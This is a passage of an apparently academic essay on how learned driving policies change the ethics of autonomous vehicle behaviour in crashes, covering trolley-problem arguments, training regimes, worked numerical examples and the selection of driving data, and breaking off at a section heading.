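# Learned Driving Policies and the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicle Behaviour in Unforeseen Conflicts

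## Explicit programming, learned driving and unforeseen conflicts

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a journey. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued for more than a decade about how such a vehicle should behave when somebody is going to be hurt, and many of them have imagined an engineer writing the answer into the software beforehand. This is explicit programming, in which people write by hand the instructions that fix what the car does in a described type of situation. By 2025, however, the best-known developers had given much of the driving to a learned driving policy, a function that maps what the car senses to what it does next. The function is fitted to data or by trial and error, so nobody writes instructions for how it responds to a particular kind of crash.

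Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead. A cyclist is riding alongside, oncoming traffic fills the other lane, and a van follows 8 metres behind. The car can brake at about 7 metres per second squared, which stops it in 14 metres. If the van's driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the van needs 28 metres to stop but has only 22, so it hits the back of the car while travelling about 25 km/h faster. If the car brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared instead, it stops after 22 metres, three metres short of the child, and the van stops about two metres behind it.

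A hand-written program deals with this scene by rules. One rule might order full braking whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path and less than three seconds away. Another might forbid the car to leave its lane while something occupies the space beside it. Under those two rules the child and the cyclist are safe and the van hits the car. An engineer who dislikes that result can add a clause: when a vehicle is following closely, brake only as hard as it takes to stop short of the pedestrian. The clause applies where its conditions hold and nowhere else. It is a discrete programming choice, a decision that fixes behaviour for one type of situation and leaves behaviour in all others unchanged. (Rules in a large program interact, so even hand-written code only approximates this.)

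A learned policy uses its weights, the many numbers adjusted in training, to turn camera images and other readings into steering and braking commands, without any line of code about vans. How hard the car brakes depends on which responses training favoured in similar scenes. If the recordings include many drivers who brake hard for a child, but few with a van so close behind, the car may well brake fully. If they include many careful drivers in dense traffic, it may brake by about the right amount, even though no engineer considered the case. To change the outcome, engineers add recordings or alter what training rewards, then train the policy again. Retraining changes weights that also determine how the car behaves in every other situation.

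### Novel conflicts and dilemma cases

The street scene is a conflict, meaning a traffic situation in which road users will collide, or come into serious danger, unless someone changes course or speed. As described, it can be resolved without hurting anyone. If the child were 10 metres ahead, it could not, because even under full braking the car would reach the child at about 26 km/h, and swerving would mean hitting the cyclist or the oncoming traffic. The scene would then be a dilemma case, a conflict in which every available action harms or endangers someone.

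A conflict is novel if neither the training data nor the written rules contain its type. Novelty therefore depends on what the developer prepared for, whereas a dilemma depends on the speeds, distances and free space in the street. A child who appears too late for the vehicle to stop presents a dilemma, but not a novel one, because every developer has foreseen it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, which can be novel without being a dilemma. The lanes past it may be clear, and a system that looked only for free space would drive by the flames. The autonomous vehicle can turn round or take another street without anyone being hurt, so the only difficulty is recognising what the scene means.

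In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), showed a clip of a similar case involving one of its driverless taxis. Some cyclists fall into the car's path, and the car swerves around them and returns to its lane. He presented the swerve as a result of training on a large body of data. The company chose to show this one success, and the clip comes with no count of how often its cars did worse in comparable situations. It does illustrate the kind of event that developers worry about most, which comes from what they call the long tail, the many situation types that are each very rare but together occur regularly. A car that handles the long tail badly will hurt people in conflicts that could have ended without harm.

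### Where learning enters a driving system

Engineers have traditionally divided the driving task into four parts. Perception uses sensor data to identify what is around the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that plan into steering angles and brake pressure. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement a modular pipeline in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*. Engineers can inspect each part separately, but errors build up as one part passes its results to the next. For example, perception might pass on "pedestrian, 25 metres" but omit the ball that rolled into the street a second earlier, which would have been the best warning available.

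Developers adopted learning early for perception. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, once used one model to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Prediction also suits learning, because developers can compare a network's forecast with where a pedestrian in recorded traffic actually walked. Control is largely a matter of physics, and conventional formulas handle it well. The ethical choices arise in planning, which proved awkward to program by hand. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, gave this difficulty as one reason Tesla moved away from separate modules. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, people's preferences vary with speed and situation, and he found that nobody could put those preferences into code very well. His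 other example was a puddle that the car could avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. In the February 2026 version of the talk, Elluswamy called this a "tiny trolley problem", which separate rules against puddles and oncoming lanes cannot settle without a view of the whole scene.

The alternative is called end-to-end driving, a term with two senses. Loosely, it means one large network that takes in camera images and puts out steering and acceleration. Strictly, it means a way of training in which developers compare the system's final output with the output they wanted, pass the error backwards through every part, and adjust all the parts together. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explaining that a system can keep its modules and still be trained end to end. The training changes the link between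 the modules. In older systems, a programmer decided which facts about a nearby vehicle to record, such as its type, speed and turn signal. With end-to-end training, the system learns the format of that record, which can then hold whatever helps the car drive, including things no programmer would have thought to list.

Developers produce the policy in two main ways. Imitation learning trains it to reproduce recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize its score under a reward function, the formula that rates outcomes. The training regime is the full set of choices about data, objective, weighting and simulation. The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of situations covered in training. A novel conflict lies outside that distribution, so the policy has to extrapolate.

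In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next. The alternative is to run the software against a recording, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens to stepping into a video replay where the other traffic does not react to the car. In a replay of the street scene, the van would brake exactly as it did in the recording, whatever the car under test did in front of it.

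### What developers disclose

Waymo published a fairly full outline of its driving system in 2025. One learned component fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects and positions so that the car can react quickly. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then checks those trajectories. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that this layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" when one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

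That sounds like a rule layer, meaning hand-written constraints that check, rank or override what a learned policy proposes. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the boundary between written and learned parts is not where an outsider would expect it. Neither document lists the constraints, and the 2025 account mentions rewards and penalties in simulation without giving their sizes. Waymo also does not say what the car does when every trajectory is risky, which matters for dilemma cases. With the child 10 metres ahead, every trajectory risks a collision, so a filter that rejects risky trajectories has none left to approve.

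Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. The claim carries some weight because Waymo says it has tried such systems. But Axios points out that it also favours the firm with the longest record of testing. Waymo has not published a comparison that would let anyone check the claim.

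Tesla is at the other end. On Elluswamy's account, its system is a single network from sensors to steering, and each car carries two chips that each hold a copy of the network and cross-check one another. This guards against a failed chip, but two copies of one policy will tend to make the same mistakes. Asked in February whether Tesla penalises collisions in its simulator, Elluswamy said that it does, either through a learned model or through explicit collision checks. He gave no figure for the penalty and did not say whether Tesla penalises hitting a pedestrian more heavily than hitting a van. In his October 2025 talk, he did not mention any hand-written layer in the car that could overrule the network. Tesla's undated web page, *AI & Robotics*, still describes 48 networks and a planning system, which does not match the talks and is presumably out of date.

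The British company Wayve likewise promotes one learned model for the whole task. But its architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI found no explanation of what it does. An announcement of Wayve's 2026 funding, on the site of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, refers to a "safety-by-design architecture", which could describe many different designs.

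The chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to other manufacturers, is the most explicit about mixing methods. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car whose driver must keep supervising, it describes an end-to-end learned stack that does the core driving alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its Halos safety system as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking. Halos can also work with Alpamayo, a family of driving models. Before acting, these models generate a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and the planned action.

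The announcement for the CLA does not explain how the car resolves a disagreement between the two stacks. They might well disagree in the street scene, where a policy trained on good drivers could brake at 4.4 metres per second squared to spare the van, while an emergency-braking rule based only on the child would require 7. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the full system. The name suggests that this part chooses between the stacks, but does not indicate what rule it uses.

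All four companies have outlined which parts of their systems learn. But they have largely left out the penalties, the constraints and the order of precedence among them, which an ethicist would want to see.

### The trolley problem and its transfer to cars

The ethical debate began with trolley cases. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In a well-known variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Many people accept pulling the switch but recoil from pushing the man. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows the philosophers Judith Thomson and Frances Kamm in reserving the name "trolley problem" for the question of why some people, using some methods, may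 kill a smaller number to save a larger one when others may not.

The trolley problem is easy to adapt to cars. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in 2009 that driverless trains might face such cases. Patrick Lin wrote in 2015 that the thought experiment might now occur in the real world, in an early philosophical paper on self-driving cars that Nyholm quotes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gives a typical road version, in which a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and the car must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. The Moral Machine, an online survey, later presented cartoon dilemmas of this sort to millions of people.

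Trolley optimists think verdicts on trolley dilemmas should guide how cars behave in similar crashes, and trolley pessimists think they should not. Nyholm defends a weaker claim than the optimists do, and a pessimist could agree with it. He thinks comparing trolley dilemmas with real crashes is bound to be useful, if only because working out where the comparison fails shows what matters in real crashes.

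In 1996, Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance that somebody must program in advance either always to put speed to the hospital first, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so. She asked whether the first program could ever be justified. Her example assumes, as does much of the later writing, that an engineer could install either program without changing anything else about the ambulance. This assumption may not hold for a learned policy, because training a car to follow a verdict about one conflict may also change its behaviour in others.

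Engineers still make wide-ranging decisions about safety and mobility when a car learns to imitate human drivers, as the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) pointed out before the present systems existed. They choose the recordings the car learns from, set the penalties and decide when a written rule should overrule the network. Each choice affects many conflicts at once, most of which nobody has imagined.

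Three questions follow. How does a learned policy generalise from the situations in its training to new types of conflict? Is there still anything like a discrete programming choice when the behaviour is learned? Which ethical norms written with a programmer in mind still bind the people who train, test and release the car?

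## Why a verdict on one conflict cannot be programmed on its own

Kamm's ambulance example works only if an engineer can program one verdict on its own. John Basl and Jeff Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reject that assumption for cars that rely on machine learning. They argue that engineers choose a training regime for the whole policy, so the ethical question is how to train the car for the full range of situations it will meet.

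Carmakers have also assumed that a verdict on one conflict can be programmed on its own. At the 2016 Paris motor show, as Nyholm recounts, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would always give priority to their owners. After an outcry, he claimed that he had been quoted out of context. His promise would make sense if Mercedes could add this priority without changing how the car drives otherwise. With a learned policy, a company can only train the car towards such a priority and then find out what else has changed.

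### The choice between training regimes

Basl and Behrends compare machine learning to teaching a dog to sit. Nobody can wire the dog's brain by hand, so the trainer lifts a treat over its nose until it sits, rewards it, and repeats this with the word "sit" until the dog responds to the word. A programmer likewise supplies examples of desirable and undesirable outputs, and the learning algorithm derives a policy from them. If developers want the car to hold its course in a certain kind of crash, they have to train it to do so, for instance by including such crashes in the examples and marking that response as the right one.

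They must also decide how much of the training to spend on crashes. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers on a team who disagree about this. One wants to train the car on ordinary driving and leave out unavoidable crashes, because the car will rarely be in one. The other wants to give half the training set to crashes, because it is extremely important that the car does the right thing in them. The first replies that so much crash training could make the car less safe the rest of the time, and even make it crash more often. Their disagreement is about values as well as engineering, because they must weigh rare, terrible events against small risks on every journey. The team's choice will determine what the car does in a crash, even if nobody on the team has discussed that crash.

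If the team leaves unavoidable crashes out of the training, the car will still do something when one happens, but nobody will have trained it to respond in that particular way. Basl and Behrends point out that if the team had good reasons for leaving these crashes out, it should not model the car's behaviour on trolley verdicts, because that would mean training the car for such crashes.

They also consider someone who draws a general principle from the standard trolley case, that we should save as many lives as possible. A trolley optimist would infer that a car must never drive into a larger group to spare a smaller one. But a team may save more lives by training the car to avoid crashes than by training it to choose well in them. If so, the principle supports building the car that avoids crashes, even if it sometimes veers into five people instead of one. The programmers can regret those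 deaths and still have followed the principle correctly.

Basl and Behrends do not claim that this regime is the best one, and they endorse no principle for choosing. They also concede that developers can produce a desired behaviour without training on crash cases. They raise the possibility that crash training makes ordinary driving worse, but their paper reports no experiment.

In 2020, Basl and Behrends could say with confidence only that machine learning was at the heart of the systems that detect objects. But a car with learned detection can still have a hand-written planner that contains a rule for one kind of crash. Their argument requires planning to be learned too, as it now is at Tesla, Waymo and Wayve, so it has more force today than when they published it. They widened the criticism in *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles* (Behrends and Basl, 2022). There they traced the error to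 a mistaken assumption about how engineers would build these cars, and drew lessons for moral arguments about any technology that uses machine learning.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Trolley Problems* (2022), the introduction to the part of the book that contains Basl and Behrends's chapter, reports that many scholars, perhaps most, are now trolley pessimists. Some of them doubt that anyone can overcome the technical obstacles to making a car follow ethical rules at all. Basl and Behrends's position is easy to confuse with this one, but it is less drastic. It allows that engineers could train a car to follow a verdict, and requires only that doing so may lead to deaths elsewhere.

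### Two regimes compared

A car can choose better in crashes and still kill more people, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in every unavoidable crash the car has one pedestrian on one side and two on the other, and that anyone it hits dies. Training regime A concentrates on keeping the car out of conflicts, while regime B spends much more of the training on crashes.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
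|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable crashes per 100 million miles | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Share in which the car hits the two pedestrians | 60% | 30% |
| Average deaths per crash | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 3.20 | 3.38 |

Regime B causes as many deaths as regime A when it has 3.2 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.46, unavoidable crashes per 100 million miles, which is 23% more than regime A has. Regime B has 2.6, so more people die under it. Even a car that always hit the single pedestrian, and so killed one person per crash, would cause more deaths than regime A if it had more than 3.2 crashes over the same distance.

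These figures leave out collisions that the car could have avoided. Suppose crash training raises the number of unavoidable crashes only to 2.3, so that 2.99 people die in them under regime B. Suppose also that ordinary driving gets slightly worse, so that deaths in avoidable collisions rise from 0.50 under regime A to 0.75 under regime B. The total is then 3.74 deaths under regime B and 3.70 under regime A. The advocate of ordinary driving mentioned both dangers, and the team would have to estimate both.

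If regime B's crash training changed only the car's choices in crashes, it would save 0.6 lives per 100 million miles, and a team that wanted to save lives should adopt it. Basl and Behrends are right that nobody can tell from the crashes alone which regime is better. A team with another principle would also need other figures. Someone who thinks it worse to steer into a person than to fail to stop for one would want to know how often each car does each, which the totals do not show.

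### How a correction spreads

The programmers' quarrel makes sense only if training for one situation affects others. Even a linear model, which is far simpler than any driving system, shows how this happens.

In two versions of a street scene, a child runs out in front of the car. In scene *x* a van follows close behind, and in scene *x′* the road behind is clear. Three features describe each scene: a child in the path, a van close behind, and a clear road behind. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so scene *x* is (1, 1, 0) and scene *x′* is (1, 0, 1). The policy multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The output is how far the car's braking is below the full 7 metres per second squared. At first the output is zero in both scenes, so the car brakes fully.

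The engineers now want it to ease off by 1 metre per second squared when a van is close behind. The error at *x* is the desired output minus the actual output, which is 1. In a standard training step, each weight changes by the step size times the error times the value of its feature at *x*. With a step size of 0.5, the weights for the child and the van each rise by 0.5. The weight for the clear road does not change because that feature is absent.

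At *x* the output rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as the engineers intended. At *x′* it rises by 0.5, because the child is there too. The general formula is:

change at *x′* = step size × error × overlap of *x* and *x′*

The overlap between two scenes is found by multiplying their corresponding features and adding the products. Scene *x* has an overlap of 2 with itself and 1 with *x′*, so the changes are 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 for *x* and 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 for *x′*.

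The engineers were thinking only about the van, but their change also makes the car brake at 6.5 m/s² instead of 7 m/s² for a child when nothing is behind it. The car now needs 14.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h, up from 13.8. If the child is 14 metres ahead, the car would have stopped just in time under the old policy, but under the new one it hits the child at about 12 km/h.

If the two scenes had shared no features, the correction would have affected only the scene it was meant for, and it would then have been a discrete programming choice. But a learned policy's successes also depend on shared features. It can brake for a child in a street it was never trained on because that scene shares features with scenes in the training data.

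Engineers who notice the problem can train on both scenes together, asking for a change of 1 at *x* and of 0 at *x′*. If they repeat the step often enough, the three weights settle at changes of ⅓, ⅔ and −⅓, which give exactly the wanted result in both scenes. But if there is a cyclist behind the car, so that there is neither a van nor a clear road, the features are (1, 0, 0) and the car eases off by ⅓ of a metre per second squared, which the engineers did not ask for either. Including *x′* in the training removed the side effect at *x′*, but only reduced it in the cyclist scene, which the engineers had left out.

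The mix of scenes in the training set also matters. Suppose the policy should brake fully for a child and not at all for a drifting plastic bag, but cannot distinguish them in poor light. If training minimises the average squared error, the policy will brake at a fraction of full force equal to the proportion of children among such scenes. With one child in every hundred scenes, the car barely slows for either. With children in half of them, it brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, half of full force, even for a bag, and the vehicles behind have to react. Each of the two programmers has reason to worry about the other's regime. The proportions matter much less where the policy can tell the cases apart.

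Neural networks follow the same formula only for a very small training step, and with the listed features replaced by sensitivities, which measure how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. If the outputs in two scenes are sensitive to the same weights in the same direction, correcting one also moves the other. The overlap can also be close to zero, and when it is negative, softer braking in one scene brings harder braking in another. It also changes during training, because the sensitivities depend on the weights. Engineers can work out the overlap in the linear model from the descriptions of the scenes, but for a network they have to measure it, or retrain the policy and test the result. The linear model explains why side effects occur, but it cannot predict how large they will be in a particular car.

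### Roff's argument from sequential decisions

Heather Roff, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects that a trolley case contains one decision with known outcomes. A car makes a long series of decisions on incomplete information, and each decision changes the situation the car faces next.

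She describes this as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. The state is how things really stand in the street, including a child whom a parked lorry hides from view. The car cannot observe the state directly. From its sensor readings and its past actions it forms a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states, and the policy maps that belief to an action. The action changes the state, new readings update the belief, and the process repeats. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

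*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Roff's own example is a tired academic with a paper to finish. A nap would be pleasant now, but she would get more sleep in total by drinking a coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early.

The most important decision may therefore come well before the crash. In the dilemma with the child 10 metres ahead, a ball rolled into the road a few seconds earlier. If the car had slowed to 40 km/h then, it could have stopped in under nine metres. A verdict on whom to hit does not cover whether to slow down for the ball.

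Roff also argues that to train a verdict into the car, developers would have to model many variations of trolley-like crashes and put the car through them hundreds or even thousands of times. For comparison, she cites Carnegie Mellon University researchers who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Simulation makes such numbers manageable for cars, but somebody still has to decide which outcome of each crash is right. Roff doubts that anyone can, given how long philosophers have disagreed. Developers could ask the public, but they would learn what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. People's choices under uncertainty are also inconsistent. In the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, which Roff mentions, people choose between gambles in ways that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

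She expected autonomous cars to run on software built around this kind of decision process, but the companies now describe large networks trained on recordings and in simulation. This matters little to her main point, because any car has to act in sequence and without full information, whatever computes its actions. Her appeal to uncertainty is weaker than her appeal to sequence. Basl and Behrends think a thought experiment can include uncertainty. For example, we can imagine a switch with an 80% chance of diverting the trolley and ask whether the bystander should still pull it. Sequence is harder to include. A thought experiment that covered what the car did in the preceding ten seconds, and what it does whenever no child follows the ball, would amount to a comparison of policies, which is what Basl and Behrends recommend.

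Either argument can nevertheless apply without the other. Roff's point about earlier decisions would still apply if engineers had written the car's planner entirely by hand, but Basl and Behrends's argument would not. A learned policy that only ever faced single decisions with known outcomes would be subject to their argument but not to Roff's point about sequence.

### Separate crash modules and targeted training

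Nyholm's 2023 survey of the trolley dispute does not cite Basl and Behrends's paper, but existing proposals and ordinary engineering techniques suggest two replies to their argument.

One reply is that an engineer can leave the learned policy alone and write a separate module that takes over once a collision is unavoidable. The module could carry out any verdict that philosophers agreed on, and it might be simple. Nyholm reports the philosopher Rebecca Davnall's view that if the car is working normally and cannot stop in time, hard braking is always safer than veering. Companies do combine written and learned parts. NVIDIA, for example, runs rule-based emergency braking alongside a learned stack.

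This reply succeeds in principle. The module is a discrete programming choice, and Basl and Behrends's argument does not exclude it. But the module has to recognise when a collision is unavoidable, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose engineers add a module to the car trained under regime A. It recognises 90% of the 2.0 unavoidable crashes per 100 million miles and cuts the average deaths in them from 1.6 to 1.3, which saves 0.54 lives. Suppose it also takes over by mistake ten times in that distance, in situations that the learned policy would have handled safely, and that each mistake kills 0.05 people on average. The mistakes kill 0.5 people, so the module is barely worth having, and with an eleventh mistake it would kill more people than it saves. These figures are invented too, but the difficulty is real because unavoidable crashes are so rare. With two of them per 100 million miles,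 a module that errs only once in ten million miles still makes five mistakes for every unavoidable crash.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), a paper that Noah Goodall first published in 2014, proposes combining rules with learning. Engineers would start with rules and later add a neural network trained on simulated and recorded crashes, in which people had scored the possible actions as more or less ethical. The network would handle situations the rules do not cover, and the rules would remain as boundaries. Goodall warns that training on too narrow a set of scenarios could teach the network unintended morals. His design lets engineers make discrete programming choices where the rules apply, but Basl and Behrends's problem returns in the situations left to the network.

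*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trains a policy specifically for crashes, using human preferences as the training signal, and evaluates it on 200 collision scenarios that people had annotated. Such an evaluation can show how the policy behaves once a collision is imminent, but not how often a car with that policy would get into collisions, and the choice between regimes A and B depended on that frequency.

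The other reply is that engineers can target the training. They might give the policy an extra input that signals an unavoidable crash and train it to behave differently when the signal is on, a technique called conditioning. In the linear model, they could make two copies of every feature, one that counts only when the signal is on and one that counts only when it is off. Crash scenes and ordinary scenes would then share no features, so correcting the policy's behaviour in one kind of scene would not change its behaviour in the other.

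If the policy used separate sets of features for crashes and ordinary driving, nothing it had learned from ordinary driving, such as how the car behaves on a wet road, would help it in a crash. It would have to learn everything again from the crash data, which is the smallest part of the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that crashes are relatively rare in the data a learning system receives, so the system may not "know" how to respond to one. Corrections would also still spread from one kind of crash to another, so training on a dilemma with a child and a cyclist could change what the car does about a motorcyclist and a bus queue.

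Engineers can also fine-tune a finished policy by training it further on a small set of chosen cases. They may let only some of the weights change and mix in ordinary scenes to keep the rest of the driving steady. The scene with the cyclist shows the limit of mixing in ordinary scenes, since the policy's behaviour stays the same in those scenes but may change in others. Still, no mathematical result prevents a large network from changing its behaviour a great deal in one kind of conflict and hardly at all elsewhere. If a developer tested a fine-tuned policy across a very wide range of scenes and found only the intended change, it would have something close to a discrete programming choice. That assurance would not extend to novel conflicts, because the tests would not contain them.

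Basl and Behrends's conclusion holds in a qualified form despite both replies. Engineers can sometimes confine a change to one type of conflict, but they have to demonstrate that they have done so and account for the drawbacks of the method they used.

### What trolley cases can still test

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends trolley cases but gives up the use of them that Basl and Behrends criticise. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had observed that trolley verdicts suit a "top-down" design with explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly work "bottom-up" with neural networks. Keeling accepts that this objection is decisive against what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a description of a crash and return the actions the car may perform.

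One such algorithm comes from the philosopher Derek Leben. It compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. If braking gives a passenger a 70% chance and a pedestrian 60%, while swerving gives them 40% and 90%, the algorithm chooses braking, because the lowest chance is 60% if the car brakes and 40% if it swerves. Keeling doubts that a real car would have these probabilities, or even the number of people involved in the crash.

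Keeling thinks trolley cases serve a different purpose. Moral philosophers distinguish a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do, from a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right. A utilitarian may believe that actions are right if they produce the most welfare, and still advise people to act out of gratitude and kindness, because they will produce more welfare that way than by calculating. Keeling uses trolley cases to find out which properties of an action matter morally, so nobody has to program the answers into a car.

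Keeling uses an example to test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters in a collision. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If an autonomous car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. The car would have to accelerate if only the amount of harm mattered. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, and infers that something else matters too, possibly the difference between killing people and letting them die. The inference does not depend on whether such a crash will ever happen, just as physicists, he notes, learn about real gases from the ideal gas law although no gas is ideal.

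Keeling gives a similar answer to the objection from uncertainty. A car that is unsure whether a pedestrian will step out can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each action, and choose the action with the highest sum. Trolley cases are meant to help settle the values, not to supply the probabilities. This answers Roff's complaint that the bystander at the switch knows what will happen, but not her point about sequence.

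Other philosophers still use trolley cases, but for different purposes. Lawlor (2022) uses the trolley method to reach a conclusion about swerving that he would hold even if the bystander ought to divert the trolley. Paulo (2023) goes further in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that direct analogies with the bystander and footbridge cases can inform judgements about certain car dilemmas, including when a car may sacrifice one person to save many. Even if he is right about the dilemmas, Basl and Behrends's argument gives a reason not to make each judgement a training target without checking the effect on other driving. Paulo also holds that a moral theory which cannot account for the trolley problem should not guide the programming of vehicles. Basl and Behrends's argument does not count against that claim, which resembles Keeling's.

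Basl and Behrends themselves use a trolley case much as Keeling suggests, to support a principle that the team then applies to its choice of training regime. A principle of saving the most lives is simple to apply, because the team can add up the deaths. The principle that Keeling draws from the motorcyclist case is harder to apply. Suppose one regime produces a car that never rams anybody, while another produces a car that rams a motorcyclist once in ten billion miles but kills fewer people overall. Keeling's account identifies what would be wrong with the ramming, but it does not establish how much weight the team should give that wrong when choosing between regimes rather than deciding on a particular collision. He leaves such questions to engineers, philosophers and other affected parties, who would work through the ethical implications of technical decisions together during design. Their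 answer will depend partly on whether a norm against killing binds the people who train a car in the same way it would bind a programmer who wrote the instruction to ram.

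## Choosing the driving examples a policy imitates

The two programmers who disagreed about crash training were arguing over what to put in a training set. For a policy that copies people, that set is a record of human driving. Developers collect drives, filter them, fit the policy to what is left, and then correct its tendency to drift from the recorded situations.

### Whose driving, and where

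In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of its test cars. To keep the quality of the data high, they excluded every mile driven wholly or partly by the software. Safety drivers drive for a living and have reason to be careful. A company that records private owners instead can collect more driving and more emergencies, but its data will also include bad habits such as tailgating.

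Recordings of real traffic also contain regional habits, as Xu and colleagues note. Suppose drivers in one city stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, while drivers in another hardly ever do. A policy trained on recordings from both cities may learn to behave differently in each. If its inputs don't distinguish the cities, it may slow down a little everywhere. That could be worse than either habit, because pedestrians cannot tell whether the car will stop.

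The choice of roads matters too. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from over ten countries. About 52% came from urban roads, 36% from motorways, 8% from residential streets and 4% from rural roads, and 84% of the driving was in daylight. They chose these proportions to match real-world driving. That is a natural choice for an engineering study, but a team that cared most about children running into the road might want far more than 8% from residential streets. Matching the data to where cars drive, rather than to where people get hurt, gives the typical journey priority over the people at risk.

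### Near misses, rule-breaking and rare events

Developers next decide which recorded clips to keep. Suppose a driver looks away, drifts towards a cyclist, notices her and steers back just in time. If the developers delete the clip, the policy loses one of its few examples of a person recovering from a mistake. If they keep the whole clip, the policy also learns to drift. They can keep only the recovery, but then somebody has to decide when the bad driving ended.

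Rule-breaking raises a similar problem. Drivers cross solid lines to get round parked vans and edge into junctions where they are legally required to wait. A policy trained only on lawful driving may sit behind the van indefinitely, but training on all driving will also teach it to speed. Baniodeh and colleagues filtered their recordings for "valid, interesting and diverse" data, but they do not say how they handled near misses or traffic violations.

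Ordinary driving will make up nearly all of the training data unless developers intervene. Ten hours of driving, sampled ten times a second, yields 360,000 moments. A two-second emergency accounts for 20 of these, or one in 18,000. If every moment counts equally in training, a policy can fail to imitate the driver during the emergency and still match the driver almost perfectly overall. If developers count each emergency moment a thousand times, the emergency makes up about 5% of the training.

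Xu and colleagues summarise current practice in a formula for the value of a recorded scene:

value = *w*₁ × risk + *w*₂ × uncertainty + *w*₃ × rarity

Risk measures how physically dangerous the scene is, uncertainty measures how unsure the current policy is about it, and rarity measures how far it lies from the existing training data. The developers set the weight of each score in the total. Suppose a near miss with a pedestrian scores 0.9 for risk, 0.2 for uncertainty and 0.3 for rarity, while a harmless lorry carrying a load of traffic lights scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With all the weights at 1, the lorry has the higher total, 1.9 to 1.4. If the developers double the weight on risk, the near miss has the higher total, 2.3 to 2.0. Measuring physical risk also requires a moral decision, because a measure that counts only the seconds left before a collision gives a near miss with a child the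 same score as one with an empty parked car.

Developers then fit the policy by adjusting its weights until it assigns the highest possible probability to the human drivers' actions, or until its planned path lies as close as possible to theirs. Engineers call the human driver the "expert", however good or bad the driving was. A path half a metre to the left of the expert's counts as the same error as one half a metre to the right, even if there is a cyclist on the right. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that deviations of similar size can be harmless in one direction and create a severe collision risk in another.

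A policy that only imitates can still contain a number that someone chose to set how assertive the car is. In Baniodeh and colleagues' simulations, the model proposes 128 possible paths every tenth of a second, and the software picks one that lies close to the rest, with a bonus for getting further along the route. The researchers set this bonus separately for each model so that all of them were about equally assertive, judged by how often the car got well ahead of the human driver in the same scene and how often it fell well behind. A larger bonus would have made the car wait less for other people, without any change to the training data.

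### How small errors compound

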